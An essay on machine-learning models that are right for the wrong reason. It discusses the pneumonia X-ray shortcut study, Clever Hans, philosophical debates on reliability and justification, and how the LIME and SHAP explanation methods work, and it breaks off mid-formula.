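# When a Model Is Right for the Wrong Reason: Deciding Whether Its Explanation Is a Basis for Trust

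## What it means for a model to be right for the wrong reason

A machine-learning model is right for the wrong reason when its outputs are correct but depend on something that people consider irrelevant, unintelligible or unacceptable. The phrase covers several different faults, and anyone deciding whether to rely on such a model, or checking that decision, needs to know which of them it has. A study of chest X-rays shows most of these faults.

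In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. They had 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The gap is probably due partly to the patients, since most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels probably also contributed, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's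 reports counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

One network was trained on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and a third on both. Indiana images were used only for testing. Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, the third network reached 0.931, well above the NIH network (0.750) and the Mount Sinai network (0.802) on new images from their own hospitals. On Indiana images, the third network reached 0.815.

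The network scored 0.931 on the mixed images, higher than on either hospital's images alone (0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai). This happened because of the pairs of sick and healthy patients that the AUC compares. Mount Sinai had most of the pneumonia, so in about 73 of every 100 pairs, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right. It also gets half of the roughly 25 same-hospital pairs right by chance and gets the remaining 2 wrong, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and it scored 0.861.

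A network can exploit this only if the image reveals which hospital it came from. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, highlighted a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. The network did not need the token, though, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

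The heatmaps highlighting the token came from the network that named hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia. People remember the token but easily associate it with the wrong network. For example, *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes the pneumonia model as having learned to detect the token instead of disease. It is reasonable to guess that the pneumonia network used the token too, but this has not been confirmed.

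When a model is right for the wrong reason, researchers often call it a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans answered strangers even when his owner, Mr. von Osten, was away, which made a deliberate trick unlikely. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes the tests he ran in the autumn of 1904 with the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Hans was right about number cards 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody present did, so he was getting a cue from the questioner. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't, which showed that the cue was visual. Pfungst then watched von Osten and saw him bend forward slightly after each question, which started the tapping, and jerk his head up slightly at the right count, which stopped it.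 Von Osten apparently didn't know he was doing this. Pfungst confirmed the finding by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20.

### How a model comes to rely on the wrong thing

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. A neural network classifier consists of layers of simple mathematical functions joined by adjustable numbers called weights. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes the training of an imaginary credit-scoring network. The developers feed in old cases and compare each output with the score a human assessor gave. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats many times. No one ever specifies which facts about a borrower should count.

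Developers hold some data out of training to test whether the model works on new cases. Zech and colleagues put 70% of their NIH and Mount Sinai patients in a training set, used another 10% to decide when to stop training, and kept 20% for the test. A network that has only memorised its training images does badly on the test images. But the test images come from the same hospitals, with the same tokens, scanners and differences in pneumonia rates, so a network that predicts pneumonia by recognising the hospital still does well on them.

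Bell and Wang explain that a developer who wants a function that turns images into correct labels can specify it only through examples. Infinitely many other functions fit those examples perfectly, and the developer has limited control over which of them training finds. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an unwanted function. It compares two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy on a standard collection of photographs. One recognized horse pictures by the horse and rider, while the other relied largely on a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures and which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the second classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction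 from "car" to "horse".

The source tag is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model's output depends on. Whatever lets a network recognise an NIH X-ray from almost any patch of it is also a feature, even if nobody has ever named or described it.

An explanation is a statement, a picture or a set of scores that shows what an output depended on. A complete record of the computation is not enough to show this. In Cappelen and Dever's story, the bank shows a rejected applicant, Lucie, the 100,000 numbers that went into her credit score and offers her a diagram with about 150,000 weighted connections. She still cannot tell whether her low income, some late payments in her twenties or her taste in Twitter accounts counted against her. An explanation has to pick out the factors that mattered, so it can pick the wrong ones.

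Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Moving a model from New York to Indiana is one example, but the shift can also happen within a single hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports on a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.76. Its AUC fell to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, whose collection ran eleven months further into the pandemic. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which covers a network of Thai hospitals, still describes models as often performing worse outside the institution that trained them, and attributes this to differences in equipment, imaging protocols, disease rates and labelling habits.

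### What led to the output and what would justify it

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody in fact acts (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). The entry's example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The expected reduction in child obesity is a normative reason for the tax. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax, and so do what the normative reason favours, but do it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

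Her motive doesn't make the tax any worse on the day it passes. But if her husband later bought a cola factory, the same motive would lead her to oppose the tax, even though the facts about obesity hadn't changed.

For this argument, a model has no motives, so its "motivating reason" for an output means the features the output in fact depended on. The normative reason is whatever would justify the output, such as signs of infection in the lung. Computer scientists draw nearly the same distinction between explanation and justification. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition on which an explanation describes how the system arrived at a prediction and a justification gives reasons to believe it. A survey quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that a justification need not describe how the decision was made. A radiologist who sees pneumonia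 on a flagged X-ray has a justification for the network's output but has learned nothing about how the network produced it.

### Three complaints that sound alike

Someone who says the pneumonia network was right for the wrong reason may be making any of three complaints, and evidence that settles one does not settle the other two.

The objection may be to the explanation, because it describes the model incorrectly. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the output depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. The story about the metal token is very plausible, but it may not be faithful to the pneumonia network, which had 6,963,081 parameters. Zech and colleagues themselves call heatmaps and similar methods "inexact". Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the suspected feature and watching the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues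 did with the source tag. For the pneumonia network, this would mean erasing the token from some X-rays, pasting it into others and checking whether the pneumonia score changes. A poor result at Indiana could not replace this test, because scanners, patients or labels could also have caused it.

An explanation can also correctly identify the feature a model uses when that feature will not stay predictive. Researchers can check for this by breaking the link between the feature and the disease, or by testing the model where the link does not exist. Zech and colleagues did both. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and trained a network on each set. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

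| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about equally well at the hospitals it was trained on and in Indiana. As the rates became more unequal, it did better at those hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital to make predictions, however they recognised it. It is weaker evidence that doing so made them worse elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the margin of error around the lowest score there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the margin around the score for equal rates (0.645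 to 0.819). In the main experiment, the network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three, 0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725, though those margins overlap too. Its score of 0.931 was a poor forecast of its performance in Indiana, but that does not make it a worse network than the other two.

The remaining complaint is that people may find a feature unintelligible or unacceptable even if it is correctly reported and predictive everywhere. Hospitals generally use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so a network that raises its pneumonia score for portable images might keep passing tests at new sites. Zech and colleagues warn that such models "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". The doctor who ordered a portable scan already knows the patient is very ill. More test data cannot resolve this complaint, because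 somebody has to say what the output is for and whether the feature serves that purpose. Their other example is the chest tube, a drain that treats a collapsed lung and shows up clearly on X-rays. A network that detects tubes finds patients whom doctors have already treated, and in an emergency department it could miss patients who need help but don't have a tube yet.

People can come to understand a feature that they couldn't interpret at first. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, and pneumonia rates differed between the two groups (41.1% and 32.8%). When the researchers went through images by hand, they found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. These differences explained how the network could tell the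 images apart, but they had nothing to do with lungs.

Someone who has to accept or reject a model therefore has a series of decisions to make, and an early answer can make some of the later ones unnecessary:

1. Is a good track record enough? Some philosophers argue that a justification can replace an explanation.
2. Does the explanation describe what the model does?
3. By which standard is the reason wrong? Bell and Wang found researchers using four: relevance to the task, generalization to new data, likeness to human judgment, and harm.
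4. How much does the rejected feature, the one that somebody says the model should not rely on, contribute to performance?
5. Will the feature hold where people will use the model?
6. Is the feature a discovery, or an artefact that the instrument, the data collection or the model itself produced?
7. If the model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, how much does that text count as evidence?
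8. Who judges whether the reason is acceptable?
9. How does the judgment go into the specification, the written statement of what the system must do, under which conditions, and what it must not depend on?
10. When is a wrong reason good enough?

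## Deciding whether a good track record is enough

Suppose a hospital's neural network has been right in case after case, but nobody there knows which features its outputs depend on. Some philosophers, called reliabilists, would say the doctors are still justified in believing the outputs. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can say why the process works.

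Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, explain the view with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but only the expert's belief is justified, because she has a way of recognising birds that usually works, while the novice is guessing. The expert couldn't describe in any detail what her eyes and brain did. Nobody thinks this makes her belief unjustified, and Smart and colleagues see no reason to apply a stricter standard to a network that has learned from millions of bird photographs and is right just as often.

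Written out for a model, the argument is:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. This network is a reliable process for cases like this one.
3. So a belief in its output is justified, whichever features the output depended on.

### What it takes to call an algorithm reliable

Much of the practical difficulty lies in premise 2, since somebody has to establish it from a limited number of cases. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out what this would take, under the name computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán means a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so the past record is only part of the evidence. The rest comes from what he calls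 reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types:

- **Technical performance.** This covers error rates, validation against independent data, the handling of the training data, tolerance to a change of domain, and whether the same methods worked in earlier systems.
- **Scientific practice.** The people who built the algorithm should have drawn on accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge of the subject. (The philosopher Emily Sullivan makes a related demand, for evidence that links a model to the thing it models.)
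- **Social construction of reliability.** Other researchers and the wider public test the algorithm, argue about it and try to replicate its results.

No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán gives no formula for weighing one against another. He does, however, reject one algorithm whose technical indicators look excellent. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and he finds no accepted body of science that connects these to the distance between a person's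 eyes.

That verdict seems right, but Durán reached it by knowing what the outputs depended on and judging that faces are no basis for calling anyone a criminal, not by consulting the track record. He designed his theory to work without looking inside the algorithm, and he didn't need to look here because the input contained only a face. With a network that reads X-rays or whole medical records, he would have to find out what the outputs depended on. So even this well-developed reliabilism sometimes requires knowing which features a model uses.

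### Friedman's test and the used car

A simpler position is that only predictions matter. The anthology *The Philosophy of Economics* (Hausman, 2007) reprints the most famous defence of this position, a 1953 essay by the economist Milton Friedman. Economists assumed that firms calculate which output will maximise their profits, but critics had surveyed businessmen and found that they made no such calculation. Friedman replied that the surveys were irrelevant because the only relevant test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions about what it was designed to explain agree with experience.

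Friedman's main example is the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², where s is the distance in feet after t seconds and g is about 32. The formula describes a fall in a vacuum, but air at sea level exerts a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thought it foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero before testing the formula. It gives very nearly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but is far off for a feather. It is also noticeably wrong for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there. Friedman wrote that people accept the formula because it works, not because they live in an approximate vacuum.

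Someone could similarly argue that if the pneumonia network finds pneumonia, it doesn't matter whether it does so by examining the lungs or by recognizing the hospital. But Friedman also held that a hypothesis must state the circumstances in which its formula works. By that standard, "this network detects pneumonia" is incomplete until someone specifies the scanners, patients and hospitals for which it is true. A person who understands air resistance can also predict that the formula will be inaccurate for the feather before dropping it.

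The economist Herbert Simon, in a 1963 comment that the anthology also reprints, doubted that anyone had tested Friedman's predictions. He argued that nobody had observed whether real firms were at their profit-maximising output, and nobody could, because an outside observer is no better than the firm at working out what that output is. Evidence about how businessmen decide was therefore some of the best available, and it was unfavourable. Simon proposed a different rule, which he called "continuity of approximation", under which the conclusions will be approximately right if real conditions are close enough to the assumed ones. This explains why the vacuum formula works for the ball, but applying the rule requires examining the assumptions.

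Hausman, a philosopher, located the error in Friedman's reasoning in a short essay called *Why Look Under the Hood?*. He reconstructs the reasoning like this:

1. A good hypothesis gives correct predictions about whatever it is supposed to explain.
2. So the only test of a hypothesis is whether it gives those correct predictions.
3. So nothing else about it, including the realism of its assumptions, matters to its assessment.

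Then he takes a used car through the same steps:

1. A good used car is safe, cheap to run and comfortable.
2. So the only test of a used car is whether it is safe, cheap to run and comfortable on the road.
3. So nothing that a mechanic finds under the hood matters.

Hausman rejects the last line. The first line can be true in both arguments, but step 2 mistakenly treats a test drive as if it covered everything the car will ever do. A buyer cares about years of driving and has seen half an hour of it. If he could easily observe the car's whole future, he would have no reason to open the hood. (A mathematical proof that a computer has checked step by step comes close to this, and nobody needs to know how a model found the proof to accept the theorem.) Since he can't see that future, a mechanic who looks under the hood can tell him something about it, especially if he plans to use the car in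 new conditions or it has already broken down.

Hausman grants that a long record makes the inspection less important, and gives the example of a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years. Some faults also don't matter for the purpose, like a broken air conditioner in Alaska. How much a record can support depends on its length and on where it comes from. After a thousand cases without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, and that limit applies to future cases only if they resemble the past ones.

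The pneumonia network's test score poorly predicted its performance in Indiana, and anyone who knew that networks could recognise the hospital from an X-ray would have had reason to doubt the score beforehand. Durán accepts that a system can be reliable in some places and not others. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though he notes that people exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgment of local doctors. Those doctors may have been wrong, but nobody could tell from the system's American record whether they were.

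### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

Hausman's objection doesn't apply to premise 1 of the reliabilist argument. Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that reliability wouldn't be enough for trust even if someone had established it. He uses "trust" to mean treating an output as sufficient for belief, without further inquiry. He thinks people should do this only when they are in a position to know that the output is correct, and a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. For example, someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is.

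His other comparison is a hypothetical court case in which a bus has caused a crash and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. A court that blamed Blue Bus in every such case would usually be right, but the 80% figure would be the same whichever company's bus had crashed. Some models may be reliable in a similar way. If 2% of patients have a disease, a network that never reports it is right 98% of the time.

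Vandenburgh argues that the missing element is safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning it is also true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. He describes a network trained to detect COVID-19 using two collections of X-rays, one from healthy patients and one from infected patients. The collections differed in how much space the images showed above the patient's shoulders, and the network detected this difference. A correct diagnosis from such a network may be unsafe, because a healthy patient in the wrong position could have received the same one. Researchers tested this by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from COVID patients' X-rays, and the network did worse on these images.

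Safety also depends on where the model is used. A detector that mistakes SARS for COVID is safe where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct COVID diagnoses are unsafe, because each patient it diagnosed correctly could easily have had SARS instead.

This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Vandenburgh gives a toy model that receives two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to report x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the model never makes a mistake. Yet an explanation of its output for x = 1 and y = 1 would reasonably list y as a contributor, although y has nothing to do with the task. A wrong feature in an explanation is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but the investigation may find that the feature causes no errors.

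The demand for knowledge is most convincing when the output is the final decision, as a verdict against Blue Bus would be. It is less convincing when a network only sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays. If 80% of the patients whose X-rays are read first turn out to be ill, the network has served its purpose, even though nobody knew beforehand that any particular patient was ill.

### Strange errors

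An oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 judgments and a medical AI in 990 of 1,000. They disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If the source with the better track record should be believed, the doctors should believe the AI. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that this doesn't follow, because counting errors doesn't show what kind of errors they are.

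Roger, a character borrowed from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, sorts photographs into cubes and other things, and he is almost always right. Occasionally, though, he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most people would then wonder whether he had ever understood what a cube was, even if his score remained excellent. People can usually ignore this problem with human experts, because they make the same kinds of mistakes as the experts and know roughly what to expect.

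Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people either can't notice or would consider irrelevant, and would strike people who knew the right answer as radically wrong. In the best-known example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors also occur with unaltered photographs. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a medical system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses and reports meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour.

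The oncologist makes 50 errors and the AI makes 10, so the AI does less harm in total unless its average error is more than five times as harmful as the oncologist's. That could happen if the oncologist's errors tend to be second-best treatments and the AI's tend to be absurd ones. Accuracy figures don't measure how harmful errors are, so a hospital comparing the oncologist with the AI should also ask for a list of the errors and how serious each one was.

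The objection has limits. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that an error can be radical when the only possible answers are yes and no, so the objection applies less to a pneumonia detector than to a system with hundreds of labels. Their examples are image classifiers from 2014 to 2021, and the rate of such errors in a current model would have to be measured separately. Vandenburgh adds that people make strange errors too. A driver in an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts will call them barns, and how much this matters depends on how likely she is to encounter one.

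An explanation wouldn't necessarily help, either. The triggers of strange errors are by definition things that people overlook or dismiss, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs say that no general theory yet predicts them. Humphreys suggested accepting only models whose outputs never stray more than a set distance from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs answer that nobody can check this for every possible input, and that the rule might exclude a more accurate model in favour of one whose errors are less extreme. They would rather tell patients about the risk and arrange compensation that doesn't depend on finding someone to blame.

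### A justification in place of an explanation

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify a belief, but they deny that it can justify every decision based on it. They argue that a decision with serious consequences for a person is morally justified only if the person can contest it and somebody is answerable for it, and a model's track record provides neither. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners on their risk of committing another crime (strictly, of being arrested again). Its scores may be accurate about a group of 10,000 prisoners, but a prisoner can't present new information or extenuating circumstances to the program. To make up for this, they want a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the model. Such procedures don't require a full explanation of the network, though it is hard to see how a prisoner could contest a score without learning something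 about what went into it.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by an automated decision have a claim to a justification (normative reasons) but not to an explanation (motivating reasons). They add that popular explanation methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but ordinarily fail to do so.

Babic and colleagues begin with paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades to relieve pain, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. That trust comes from clinical trials and from confidence in the agencies and doctors behind them. The argument draws on the bioethicist Alex John London, who compared medical AI with poorly understood drugs in 2019. The example shows that people can reasonably trust what they don't understand, but a network tested at two hospitals is in a much weaker position. Paracetamol has a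 far more extensive track record than Hausman's Mustang, and human bodies probably differ less from one hospital to the next than scanners and record-keeping do.

Understanding how a model works doesn't guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donated organs. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who learns how the rule works will trust it less.

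They offer this as evidence that explanations matter less than people think, but it can equally support the opposite. Suppose that 100 of the patients in the queue drive red sports cars and that each would otherwise have an even chance of an organ. The rule gives organs to about 45 of them instead of 50. Under a fair rule, chance alone would produce 45 or fewer about 18% of the time, so an auditor who studied only the outcomes would probably find nothing, even if he thought to check for cars. Someone who read the rule would find the fault in a minute. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that understanding can be sufficient for distrust, which makes a model's reasons worth knowing for anyone still deciding whether to trust it.

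Their main analogy is an American appeals court. The appeals judge generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. He doesn't ask what motivated her. Even if she is a former prosecutor who favours the police, her decision stands if the reasons in her opinion support it. In another footnote, they make an exception for a judge who took a bribe.

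The exception is more important than its place in a footnote suggests, because it shows that sound reasons aren't all that matters. A bribe matters even when the opinion is well argued, partly because a bribed judge, like the corrupt Chancellor, can't be relied on in the next case. An appeals court can ignore most motives because it reviews one decision at a time. But a hospital that adopts a network accepts thousands of decisions the network hasn't made yet, and knowing what the network's outputs depend on helps predict how those decisions will turn out.

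Babic and colleagues suggest that a justification for a patient's place in a kidney queue might cite the patient's need, the chance of a successful transplant and the years of life gained, along with a commitment never to consider race. A justification can appeal to the process, the outcomes or both. They argue that people have to do this moral reasoning themselves, because no collection of facts determines which principle should come first. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if they cannot readily understand it.

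One of their own cases shows the difficulty with this. In a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The refusals are still justifiable if the White patients really are sicker, but may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The refusal figures are the same either way, so nobody can tell whether the decisions were justifiable without finding out what they depended on.

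### The audience of 53

A wrong reason sometimes seems to do no damage, though in all the objections so far it counts against the output. The philosopher Ted Warfield described a speaker who counts 53 people in his audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted somebody twice, and there are really 52. His premise is false, but it would be odd to deny that he knows he has enough handouts.

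Peter Klein, another philosopher, holds that people in such cases can gain knowledge from a false belief. *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge* (Hofmann and Kohl, 2025) discusses one of his examples, in which parents tell their daughter Virginia that Santa will put presents under the tree on Christmas Eve. She infers that there will be presents in the morning, and Klein holds that she knows it. He argues that a second line of reasoning leads to the same conclusion using only truths. Virginia hasn't used this "path not taken", as he calls it, but he thinks its existence is enough to make her belief knowledge.

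Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, replies that the false belief in these cases is not essential. In one of his examples, Ted's excellent watch shows 2:58 when the time is 2:56, and Ted concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at 7. Montminy argues that if Ted learned it was not exactly 2:58, he would still believe that it was about three o'clock and that he had plenty of time, because most people know that when a good watch is wrong, it is wrong by a little. Ted's knowledge therefore never depended on the false belief.

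Montminy then takes that background knowledge away. Ted knows that his watch sets itself by radio signals from an atomic clock, but he has no idea what it does when the signal fails. If he learned that it wasn't 2:58, he would have no reason to think that it was anywhere near three. Montminy argues that in this version Ted didn't know that he was on time. The existence of Klein's other path doesn't help him, because he would have no evidence for it once he learned that it wasn't 2:58.

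Warfield had anticipated this kind of reply and thought it would count too many beliefs as knowledge. In his example, a man sees a toy dog in the yard, takes it for a real one and concludes that there is an animal in the yard. He is right, but only because a squirrel is hiding behind a bush. "There is a dog or a squirrel in the yard" is true, the man would accept it, and it supports his conclusion, yet he plainly doesn't know that conclusion. Montminy answers that the person has to know the nearby truth. The man has no evidence of a squirrel, whereas Ted has good evidence that it is about three.

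Hofmann and Kohl agree that the speaker's conclusion doesn't depend on the falsehood, but they give him different premises. These are that his count came to 53 and that his counts in a room like this one are off by about five at most. It follows that there are fewer than 100 people. Both premises are true, and neither mentions the exact size of the audience. Hofmann and Kohl think that scientists gain knowledge from simplified models in a similar way, by knowing how precisely to read them.

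On either Montminy's account or theirs, a person can rely on a false ground when a nearby truth supports the same conclusion and the person's evidence for that truth would still hold up once the person learned that the ground was false.

A metal token on an X-ray is neither true nor false, so for a model the falsehood has to be something the user believes. A doctor at Mount Sinai may believe that the pneumonia network found signs of infection in the lungs, when it actually recognised the hospital. If she finds this out and her only evidence was the network's high score on images from both hospitals together, she has lost her reason for relying on it, because all her patients come from one hospital. If somebody had measured the network on Mount Sinai images alone, she still has that lower score and can decide whether it is good enough.

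The nearby truth must also support the same conclusion. If the network responds to signs of a portable scanner, the nearby truth is that the patient was probably too ill to move, which supports seeing the patient soon but not a diagnosis of pneumonia.

Diagnoses also have less room for error than head counts. The speaker could have missed 47 people and still had enough handouts, but a diagnosis is either right or wrong. When there are hundreds of possible labels, errors can be strange, so a doctor can't assume that a wrong diagnosis is at least close, as Ted did with his watch's readings. With a measured error rate, she knows how often to expect a mistake among patients like hers, which is all she needs for many purposes.

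### When to examine the reasons

Someone deciding about a model should look into what its outputs depend on if any of these conditions holds:

- **People will use it outside the conditions in which somebody has tested it.** A different hospital, scanner or group of patients counts, and so does the same hospital after its patients have changed. Knowledge of the features can give a warning before the failures arrive.
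- **Nobody will be able to observe its errors.** A prisoner who stays in prison because of a high risk score never gets the chance to prove the score wrong. The record will look clean whether or not the score deserves it, as Simon complained of the predictions about firms.
- **Somebody owes the affected person a justification.** Babic and colleagues suggest that this is so for decisions about scarce resources and decisions with very severe consequences, and the law sometimes requires reasons as well.

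A good track record is enough for an app that names birds for walkers, if its developers have tested it on the birds of the region and the walkers can check its answers against a field guide, because none of these conditions applies. A hospital in Indiana meets the first condition as soon as it installs the pneumonia network. If it uses the network's scores to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, it also meets the third.

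## Checking that the explanation describes what the model does

Nobody can call a model's reason wrong without first knowing that it is the model's reason. A convincing explanation may still be unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They imagine software that highlights random meaningful words in a text when a classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, so they would make better decisions with the software than without it, even though the highlights would be unrelated to what the outputs depended on. Better user decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

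Users' opinions aren't evidence of faithfulness either, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prisoner's risk score. They also expect every explanation to be somewhat unfaithful, because simplifying a model loses information. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task and kind of input. The reasoning that language models write out can also be unfaithful.

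### How LIME and SHAP work

Many explanations are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to one output. LIME and SHAP are two of the most common methods for calculating these numbers. Both can work without looking inside the model, by changing the input and recording the output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. One of their examples is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and got 94% of new posts right. To explain its output for one post, LIME goes through four steps:

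1. It makes many copies of the post, often thousands, and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the results, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount and only a few words may count.

The amounts in the formula are the explanation. For this classifier, they pointed to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" came from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

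Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of LIME. It can attribute a prediction only to the pieces it removes, which for a photograph are patches of similar pixels. If a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned all over, no set of patches will explain that. The simple formula may also fit the model badly, even for copies very similar to the original, when the effect of one word depends on another. LIME can measure how well the formula fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this measurement.

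SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among cooperating players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

Suppose a pneumonia network has an average score of 0.10 and gives 0.90 to a patient whose X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the lung and signs of a portable scanner. Its expected scores with less information are:

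| Known about the X-ray | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Portable scanner | 0.30 |
| Cloudy patch | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If the scanner comes first, it adds 0.20 and the patch then adds 0.60. If the patch comes first, it adds 0.30 and the scanner then adds 0.50. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the scanner gets (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35 and the patch gets (0.60 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.45. These add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10.

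For n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

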